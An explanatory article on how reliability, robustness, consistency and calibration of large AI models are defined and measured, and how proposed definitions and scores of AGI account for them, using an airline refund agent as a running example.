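# Reliability and robustness of large AI models as requirements for general intelligence

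## What it means to call a large model reliable

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and often works with images and code, using patterns from enormous amounts of training data. Such a model is reliable to the extent that it gets the same task right on every attempt, copes when circumstances change, states things that are true, and gives a usable signal when an answer may be wrong.

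These properties determine how useful a model is at work. They also affect whether any existing system counts as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the company suggested that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Musser responded in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning had shifted. Musser argued that AGI arrived years ago by some older definitions, while today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

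### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far, computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities and picks one token. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation.

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through an example with a vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. To convert these scores to probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program then picks a word at random with those probabilities, so about two-thirds of runs continue with "cat", a quarter with "ball" and a tenth with "car".

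Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, which divides the scores before the conversion. At a temperature of 0.5, "cat" is drawn close to nine times in ten, and at 2 only about half the time. Developers can also take the most likely token every time, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) calls greedy decoding. This reduces inconsistency, but choosing the most likely next word does not always lead to the best text, and greedy output tends to be flat and to fall into repetitive loops, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026). Greedy decoding also does not guarantee identical runs, because tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen.

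The same paper shows how small probabilities add up over a long answer. If each token has a 3% chance of being implausible, the chance of at least one implausible token in 500 is 1 − 0.97^500, or nearly 100%. The paper goes too far in concluding that a single such token derails everything after it because the model conditions on its own earlier output. An odd word need not be an error, and developers can exclude the least probable tokens before sampling. Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to drop a bad idea. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, illustrates this with a riddle about coffee. A model without such steps answers "sugar cube" and generates a long justification for it, while a "reasoning" model tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settles on the beans. Still, two runs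 on the same question can begin differently, and not every run recovers from a bad start.

Training determines how likely a model is to give each possible answer. During pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections whenever it makes a mistake, which for a language model mostly means a poor prediction of the next token. Much of the post-training that follows is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, where software can often check an answer, on correctness. Both kinds of reward make some answers more likely than others, but neither gives the model a rule that it must obey.

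An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database and acting on its surroundings. Its results can depend heavily on the scaffolding or "harness", the software that connects the model to its tools. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments whose goals the player has to work out, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. The second harness preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

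In *An Exam for Active Observers*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap on picture puzzles, such as following a rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%. In mid-2026, no model they tested solved more than 10.6% of the puzzles unaided, while agents that could write and run their own image-analysis code solved between 24.7% and 50.6%, so any claim about a model's performance also depends on the set-up around it.

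### Hard mathematics and easy pictures

Most public evidence about what models can do comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme. The headline score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right, sometimes averaged over several attempts at each.

By this measure, the strongest models are close to the maximum score on some very hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are distributed. He found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it runs to 17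 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, two Lean organisations certified it as correct, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collects 522 questions about photographs and video clips that any attentive adult should be able to answer, such as whether a car will fit between two parked ones or why a person stopped running after a bus. The team discarded about 85% of the questions they drafted because they required expertise or reviewers disagreed on them. Twenty people answered 93.1% of the questions correctly. GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning effort, scored 53.6%, the best result among 25 models.

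Large models also have trouble counting. In *Give the Model a Finger* (2026), even the strongest models tested gave the exact number of objects in only about a fifth of photographs containing 61 to 80 objects. A person could do this task, though they would find it tedious and would probably want to point at the objects as they counted.

A model can fail a question because it lacks an ability or because it is erratic, and only the second kind of failure is unreliability. A score of 53.6% could come from a model that always answers the same 54% of questions correctly and never the rest, or from an erratic model that has slightly better than even odds on every question. The error analysis by Guo and colleagues suggests a missing ability. On questions that five or more models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models went wrong for the same reason, and perception accounted for just over half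 of all failures. Chance in the sampling would scatter the errors more widely. Repeated runs on each question would distinguish the two explanations better than classifying first attempts can.

In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) studied successive generations of OpenAI's models and found that several limitations persisted despite the improvements, including false statements, sensitivity to the wording of a request and uneven behaviour across subjects. These are different faults, and an ordinary office task is enough to show the difference.

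### An agent that handles refunds

Suppose an airline puts an AI agent in charge of refund requests. The agent reads the passenger's message, looks up the booking, checks the fare rules, and either pays or explains why it will not. In a test of 1,000 requests, it handles 900 correctly.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that average success rates cannot separate an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random. Suppose an airline's agent handles 90% of booking requests correctly. If it always fails on group bookings and never on individual tickets, the airline can send group bookings to its staff and let the agent handle the rest. If it fails one time in ten on requests of any kind, the staff have to check everything or accept the errors.

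Capability is what a model can do in at least some of its attempts. An agent that refunds nine in ten tickets correctly is clearly capable of the task, but it lacks consistency, which means producing the same quality of result each time it repeats a task. For some purposes, consistency hardly matters. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to come out right only once, and Lean checkers can reject invalid attempts. Consistency matters more at the refund desk, where there is no such checker and the agent gets one attempt per passenger.

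Consistency alone has little value, since an agent that refused every request would be consistent. A consistent agent can also fail when conditions change. Robustness means maintaining performance when the input or environment changes. For example, a passenger might write "I want my money back" where the test messages said "please refund my ticket", or the database might start returning dates in a different format. If the database starts putting the day first and the agent still reads 04/03 as April 3 instead of March 4, it will reject a valid claim on every attempt.

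Factual reliability is separate from handling the transaction correctly. The agent might pay the right sum on every run, however the request is worded, and still tell the passenger that she has 90 days to claim for her hotel when the airline's policy allows 30. A plausible but false or unsupported statement like this is usually called a hallucination. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal decided a real case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

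Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. Of the decisions an agent marks as 90% certain, nine in ten should be correct. An agent that is right 97% of the time but labels every decision "certain" is poorly calibrated, and its labels don't distinguish its 30 mistakes in 1,000 from its successes. Confidence scores also need discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't show which answers to check.

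A system can also be reliable without being very capable. An agent that can refund only simple one-way tickets, and passes everything else to a human, may be thoroughly reliable within those limits, and some airlines would prefer it to a more capable but less reliable agent.

Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions of reliability as independent of raw capability. This is right as a matter of definition, but an agent with a very high average success rate has little room to be inconsistent. If its failure rate averages 1% across all types of request, at most 2% of those types can have a failure rate of 50% or more. An average success rate of 70% or 90% leaves much more room for erratic behaviour.

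### Reliability as engineers use the word

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI a long-established definition from aircraft and reactor engineering. A system is reliable if it performs its intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated operating conditions. A claim of reliability therefore needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions (the "operating envelope") and evidence. For the refund agent, the claim might be that over one month, on requests in English about tickets that the airline itself sold, the agent pays the wrong person in fewer than one case in 100,000. "Scores 97% on a customer-service benchmark" is a different type of claim, because it specifies no period or conditions of use and treats all failures as equal.

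Older fields have strict standards for reliability. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways a reactor might fail.

No benchmark of ordinary size can show that a system meets a failure rate as low as the aviation target. As a statistical rule of thumb, if a system passes n independent trials without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A model that answered all 522 questions of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* correctly would therefore have shown a failure rate below roughly one in 170, and only for questions of that sort. Supporting the aviation target by trial alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight. To meet the target, engineers also analyse the parts and the ways each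 can fail, and they require flight-critical software to execute deterministically. A neural network is much harder to analyse this way, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions that someone wrote and can inspect.

Severity drops out of an average altogether. Pan and colleagues offer a simple measure that puts it back:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

Risk is the probability that the system breaks one of its requirements, multiplied by the expected harm when it does. Suppose one agent errs in 1% of refunds at an average cost of $20 per error, and another errs in 0.1% at an average cost of $2,000. The second agent is more accurate but carries ten times the risk, $2 per request compared with 20 cents. Estimates of this risk can still be too low, because most failures of AI agents are harmless and a few are very bad, so the expected harm may depend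 on events that nobody has seen yet.

Failure counts are also misleading without a record of how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues illustrate this with driverless cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements, meaning exits from autonomous mode, and Zoox reported 58. But Waymo had only 0.083 disengagements per thousand miles, about a seventh of Zoox's rate of 0.593. For software agents, the equivalent of mileage would be hours of work or the number of actions taken, and public records of AI incidents seldom include either.

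Test results also go out of date. When the airline rewrites its fare policy, switches to a newer model or renames a field in its database, the old results no longer cover the changed system, and somebody has to test the affected parts again. Adding a second agent to check the first gives less protection than adding a second engine to an aircraft. Two engines rarely fail for the same reason at the same time, but agents that run on the same model tend to fail together, so the second may well approve the same wrong refund.

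## Reliability in definitions and scores of general intelligence

Most definitions of AGI describe how well a system must perform, and on how many kinds of task, but don't limit how often it may fail. An airline, by contrast, can specify what counts as a failed refund and how many failures it will accept.

In 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, defined AGI as flexible, general intelligence "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) lists this alongside about a dozen other definitions. Because people make mistakes too, a system could meet Marcus's standard without being perfect. He also proposed a test of five tasks, one of which builds on the challenge of making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The test is looser than his definition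 in one respect, because a single system passes if it succeeds at three or more of the tasks, even if it fails completely at the others.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

The most mathematical definition is much older than today's models. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter began with an informal idea of intelligence as the general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turned it into a formula:

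Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, which sets the probabilities of what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets. The goal enters the formula through the reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
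- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, 2^(−K(μ)).
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Reliability affects the score only through V, the agent's expected reward. An agent that receives a reward of 0.5 on every run has the same V as one that receives 1 on half its runs and 0 on the rest.

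Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent can sometimes fail. They imagine a questioner who pays a player $10 for each "Yes" but, unknown to the player, will shoot them for saying it in the thirteenth round. They argue that "Yes" is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows, and that a less intelligent player who happens to say "No" is just lucky. One of their sample agents acts at random one time in ten but still ranks above Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because it can learn a little in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

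The formula does reward some robustness, since an agent can get a very high score only by doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. But "simple" here means that a short program can describe the environment, not that people find it easy. A program that generates realistic street scenes would be very long, so an agent that could not count parked cars would lose almost none of its score. The formula gives simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this reason. In addition, no program can compute K in general, so researchers can only approximate an agent's score.

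### Definitions that compare AI with people

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition implies reliability, because an autonomous system has nobody to catch its errors, and outperforming people at paid work must include avoiding expensive mistakes. For example, an AI agent that handles refunds correctly 90% of the time doesn't outperform staff who handle them correctly 99% of the time. But the charter doesn't specify a failure rate, and the word "most" allows the system to fail at a great deal of work.

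Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems by comparing their performance with that of humans. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" system performs at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" requires outperforming all humans. Morris and colleagues put the general-purpose models of around 2024 at "Emerging", below all of these levels.

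Whether these thresholds require reliability depends on how testers score the tasks. Suppose the median claims handler settles 95 of 100 standard claims correctly. A system that also settles 95 correctly reaches the 50th percentile whether it always fails on the same five claims or on a different five every day, and even if its errors cost far more than the handler's. If the testers allow ten attempts at each claim and count the best one, a much weaker system will pass. The thresholds therefore at most imply reliability, and only as part of an average.

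*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a scale that explicitly includes robustness. The scale groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes an agent's lowest result in each family. An agent with results of 95, 93 and 40 in one family gets 40. To reach a level, the agent must pass a threshold in every family, and its performance may fall only by a limited amount when testers perturb the tests. Using the lowest result makes a weakness hard to hide, but the score then depends heavily on the number of tests, because adding a test can lower the result and can never raise it.

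DeepMind's newest framework keeps the comparison with people but has no overall score. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Testers would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the system's percentile on each faculty. A score below the human median on any faculty would count as a significant weakness.

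This framework covers parts of reliability. Metacognition includes calibration and noticing one's own errors, and perception includes counting objects. But the framework doesn't list consistency as an ability. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps, but they treat this as noise that makes a score uncertain. Testers can reduce the noise by averaging over more runs, but an erratic system and a steady one can then receive the same score.

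### What Hassabis means by consistency

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has repeatedly said that current systems lack the consistency AGI would need. In May 2025 he suggested that a team of experts should need a couple of months to find an obvious flaw in an AGI, whereas anyone could find one in the systems of the time within minutes. That August he pointed out that Google's Gemini could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in school mathematics. He drew the same contrast at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he listed consistency, continual learning and long-term planning as the main gaps.

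Hassabis is mostly comparing a model's performance across different tasks, not across repeated attempts at one task. He calls uneven performance "jagged", and researchers have since built an index to measure it. A model that solved every olympiad problem but failed the same piece of school arithmetic on every run would have this fault, even though it was perfectly consistent from run to run. He has also mentioned that models' elementary mistakes depend on how someone poses the question, which is a matter of robustness. Still, his statements are mainly evidence that a leading developer considers evenness across tasks necessary for AGI. They are much weaker evidence about run-to-run consistency, and people who quote them in support of a general "reliability requirement" overstate what he said.

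### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to turn a definition of AGI into a score. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of statistical work on which mental abilities are correlated in people. Most major intelligence tests now follow this theory. The score has ten parts worth 10 points each, and a total of 100 means AGI.

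| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
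| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Some versions of the paper give GPT-5 a total of 58, with 5 points for working memory, but the detailed scores for that ability add up to 4. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models on their website. The scores therefore cover only older models and don't show how GPT-6 Astra would do.

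This scheme includes factual reliability under memory retrieval, which has 6 points for fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil within a minute, and 4 for avoiding hallucinations. To earn those 4 points, a model must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without searching the internet. Both models scored 4 points for fluency and none for avoiding hallucinations. A model that regularly made up facts but matched people at everything else would still score 96.

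Other kinds of reliability get little attention. A model earns one point for remembering a user's preferences and applying them consistently over time. Some tests require a set accuracy, such as 85% on an exercise in which the model has to spot repeats in a stream of sounds and images. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar ones, mainly to catch models that have trained on the test. Consistency across attempts is not one of the ten abilities, and calibration has no points of its own.

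Hendrycks and colleagues require testers to switch off search during memory tests so that the results reflect the model's own memory. They use the term "capability contortion" for cases where a strength or an outside tool covers for a weakness, as when a model looks up facts that it cannot recall accurately. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are increasingly hard to separate and people use the whole system anyway. They concede that a test of memory for historical facts then becomes a test of internet search. The two approaches can produce very different reliability results for the same model. Testing the whole system is more useful to a buyer who will have the same tools, while testing without tools is more informative about the model's own intelligence.

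### Arithmetic and geometric averages

Adding up the ten scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. GPT-5's full marks in reading and mathematics offset its zero for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

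A low score reduces a geometric mean much more than an ordinary (arithmetic) mean. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. If two abilities both score 50%, both means are 50%. If they score 90% and 10%, the arithmetic mean is still 50%, but the geometric mean is 30% (the square root of 90 × 10). If they score 100% and 0%, the geometric mean is zero.

GPT-5's scores of 9, 10, 10, 7, 4, 0, 4, 4, 6 and 3 add up to 57 out of 100, but their geometric mean is zero because one score is zero. If GPT-5 had scored 1 instead of 0 on memory storage, its total would have risen to 58 and its geometric mean to about 49%. The geometric mean is too sensitive to a single point to be the only measure, particularly when that point depends on where a tester sets the pass mark.

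Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, deals with this by using a whole range of averages. They all come from one formula, in which s₁ to sₙ are the scores and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter still, and as p falls further the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati plots the result for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the curve. On this measure GPT-4 gets 7% and GPT-5 gets 24%, compared with 27% and 58% for the ordinary mean. (Fourati uses the higher total for GPT-5.)

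Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down. As a result, Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, although the true value is zero. Making the tiny number a thousand times smaller would halve that figure. Keeping the zeros would lower the headline figure only from 24% to about 22%.

Fourati also argues that 24% is more realistic because GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because the two percentages measure different things on different scales, so there is no reason they should match. The choice of tests matters at least as much as the formula. When Fourati applied the same method to 17 public benchmarks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, but none of those benchmarks tests the ability to store new memories, on which GPT-5 scored zero.

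The way subscores are grouped into abilities also affects the result, and this is the bigger problem for reliability. Fourati's headline formula does not use GPT-5's zero for hallucination directly, because Hendrycks and colleagues had already added it to the fluency score to make 4 out of 10. If avoiding hallucination had been an eleventh ability, that zero alone would have made the geometric mean zero. The effect is large in Fourati's appendix, where combining the parts of on-the-spot reasoning with a geometric mean lowers GPT-5's score for that ability from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights.

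Fourati describes the measure as one of "robustness", which here means robustness to the choice of average. A high score means that a system has no very weak ability among those tested, though the system could still be erratic on all of them.

### Stability as part of intelligence

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, comes closest to putting reliability inside the definition of general intelligence. He starts with a model that scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems in a fresh session tomorrow. In his view, the 70% measured something temporary. He compares intelligence to a biological species, whose members share a cluster of traits held together by mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry. He likewise defines general intelligence as a set of abilities plus the mechanisms that keep them in place under stress. He proposes three indices, each from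 0 to 1.

**Profile stability** (pCSI) measures how well a model keeps its pattern of strengths and weaknesses after a disturbance, such as a delay of several days, the loss of a tool or a rewording of the questions. Testers score the ten abilities before and after each disturbance and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. They average the correlations over all the disturbances to get r, then convert it with the formula (1 + r)/2. A result of 1 means the pattern stayed the same.

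The **durable learning** index (dCSI) is the average share of newly learned material that a system retains. Testers teach the system something new, check that it has learned it, and test it again after one day, three days and a week, in new sessions without notes or tools. A system that scores 80% at first and 40% after a week has retained half.

**Error decay** (eCSI) measures how much and how steadily a system's error rate falls over several attempts at a hard task, usually five, with a little feedback after each. The index multiplies the improvement by one minus the backsliding. Suppose the error rates are 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%. The rate falls from 80% to 20%, so the improvement is 60/80, or 0.75. The only rise is 10 points out of 80 points of total movement, so the backsliding is 10/80, or 0.125. The index is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

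Reynolds combines profile stability, error decay and durable learning with a geometric mean. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on them gets the cube root of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.545, while the ordinary mean would be 0.67. These numbers are illustrative, as he did not test any model. He predicts that if two systems have ordinary scores within five points of each other but differ by 0.2 or more in stability, the steadier one should do noticeably better in real use within six months, and he says that a failure of this prediction would count against the idea.

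The first index uses a correlation, which compares only the shape of two profiles, so a system that lost half its score on every ability would still get a perfect 1. Reynolds recognises this and adds a separate measure for the overall level. But a correlation is also uninformative when scores barely vary across abilities. If a system scored about 95% on all ten abilities in both tests, give or take a point of random noise, the noise in the two tests would be unrelated, so r would be near 0 and the index near 0.5. A model with very uneven abilities could easily get 0.95. The index would therefore penalise the even profile that Hassabis and Fourati are asking for.

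None of the three indices measures consistency, meaning how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same task under the same conditions. Durable learning tests memory, and error decay allows feedback between attempts. Reynolds has made a good case that a single snapshot is not enough to show general intelligence, and his disturbances are sensible tests of robustness.

His proposed weights also conflict with his argument. He objects to giving every ability 10 points because a system that cannot store memories is missing something essential. Yet his sample weighting, which relies on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, gives storage only 7% and reasoning 14%. These weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to about 64.

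### The trouble with human tests

All of these scores draw in part on the study of people. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory rests on the finding that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in others, so a short test can give evidence about abilities it doesn't cover. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, so that inference is unsafe for models, and the ten human categories may not be the right way to divide up their abilities.

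AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to the literature on human testing, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues did use that literature, but the evidence for their categories comes from people. They concede that their weights are one choice among many and that their examples are specific to English. Burnell and colleagues expect some parts of human cognition to be irrelevant to AI, and expect AI systems to have abilities with no human counterpart. They also fault earlier benchmarks for lacking sound comparisons with human performance. That criticism applies to Hendrycks and colleagues' score out of 100, which measures AI systems against an idealised adult who has mastered everything on the list.

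Another objection is that developers can train models for the specific tasks on any fixed list. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that enough training data can produce skill at particular tasks without any gain in general reasoning. Choosing the tasks, and how much each one counts, also requires a view of what AI is for. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) questions the apparent neutrality of frameworks such as "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues presented as a common language for measuring progress. Giving 4 points in 100 to not making things up reflects one such view, and a hospital would probably give it more weight.

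Human testing also explains why these definitions rarely mention consistency. Psychologists usually apply the term "reliability" to the test rather than to the person taking it. If someone scores 110 on Monday and 104 on Friday, psychologists normally treat the difference as measurement error around a stable ability. That is reasonable for adults, whose abilities seldom change much in a week. But some of the variation in a language model's scores comes from how the model picks each word, and users encounter that variation every time they ask a question.

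## Consistency across repeated attempts at the same task

An AI agent that handles airline refunds gets only one attempt per passenger, so the airline needs to know how often the same request would succeed on one run and fail on the next. Researchers measure this by giving a model the same task several times and counting its successes.

### At least once, or every time

Two scores summarise repeated attempts. pass@k ("pass at k") is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

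The formulas are simple if every run succeeds with the same probability p and the runs are independent, so that one result has no bearing on the next. The chance that all k runs succeed is p multiplied by itself k times. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and in every other case at least one succeeds:

pass^k = p^k

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of four runs succeeds (pass@4) is 1 − 0.1^4 = 0.9999, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 0.9^4 = 0.656. Despite its nearly perfect pass@4, the model fails at least one of the four runs more than a third of the time. To reach 99% on pass^4, it would have to succeed on 99.75% of single runs.

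Programmers adopted pass@k for code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several attempts. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where no such check exists. In its tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and uses software tools to change orders and bookings. Rabanser and colleagues, who have their own consistency metrics, consider these tasks well suited to testing reliability, partly because the agent must follow explicit rules, such as those on refunds and change fees.

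*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded on 61% of attempts at the shop tasks but had a pass^8 of only 25%. (The paper prints the second figure as "pass@8", which must be a slip, because pass@8 can never be lower than the single-run rate.) If GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, the formula would have given a pass^8 of 0.61^8, or about 2%. The actual figure was much higher because some tasks were much easier for GPT-4o than others.

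A benchmark's pass^k is an average over tasks, so it depends on how a model's failures are spread. These three imaginary models all succeed on 90% of attempts at a set of ten tasks:

| Model | Success rate by task | pass@4 | pass^4 | pass^4 divided by average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 99.99% | 65.6% | 0.73 |
| B | 100% on eight, 50% on two | 98.75% | 81.25% | 0.90 |
| C | 100% on nine, 0% on one | 90% | 90% | 1.00 |

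Model C is perfectly consistent, but its pass^4 is only 90% because it cannot solve the tenth task. Pass^k falls both when a model lacks an ability and when it is inconsistent. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts the customer-service tasks into Southeast Asian languages, therefore also reports the ratio in the last column, which removes most of the effect of overall ability. For GPT-4o on the shop tasks, the ratio was about 0.41.

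*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them on every run or only on some. It then compares two versions of an agent on each task. If, after a change, the agent starts solving 12 tasks on every run but stops doing so for 10 others, the net gain of two could easily be luck. Gaining 12 and losing one would be much stronger evidence that the change improved the agent.

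### Estimating the scores from a few runs

Testers don't know p, so they must estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. The obvious estimate, the observed success rate raised to the power k, is too high on average. Suppose p is 0.5, so the true pass^2 is 0.25, and the tester runs the task twice. A quarter of the time both runs succeed and the estimate is 1. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 0.5^2, or 0.25. The rest of the time both fail and the estimate is 0. These estimates average 0.375.

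*τ-bench* gives a formula without this bias. If c of n runs succeed, then for that task

pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the chance that k runs drawn at random from the n all turn out to be successes. Any k of the runs are a fair sample of k attempts, so the estimate is correct on average. With five successes in six runs and k = 4, it is 5/15, or one third, whereas the obvious method gives (5/6)^4, or 0.48. The matching formula for pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

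The choice of formula affects published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 runs on each of 507 business tasks. GPT-5.2 succeeded on all 20 runs for 44 tasks (8.7%), so the unbiased formula would give a pass^20 of 8.7%. The paper reports 11.75% because its estimator gives partial credit to tasks that failed only a few runs. A task with 19 successes in 20 runs counts as 0.95^20, or about 0.36, when it should count as zero. The paper's other pass^20 figures are probably somewhat too high for the same reason.

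Those tests required 10,140 runs per model. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025) names the cost of repeated runs as a major obstacle. This cost helps explain why many well-known agent benchmarks report only the success rate of single attempts.

### Why the same question gets different answers

The most obvious cause of variation between attempts is the random sampling of each token. In tests where another language model plays the customer, the customer's messages also vary from run to run. An agent's pass^k on such tasks therefore partly reflects how well it handles different phrasings of the same request.

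Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always take the most likely token, but its output can still vary between runs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab traced this remaining variation to computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the total. With three significant digits, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

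A graphics chip normally repeats a calculation exactly if everything about the job is the same. But a company's servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers, which can change the rounding. The wording of a user's answer can therefore occasionally vary with how busy the server is.

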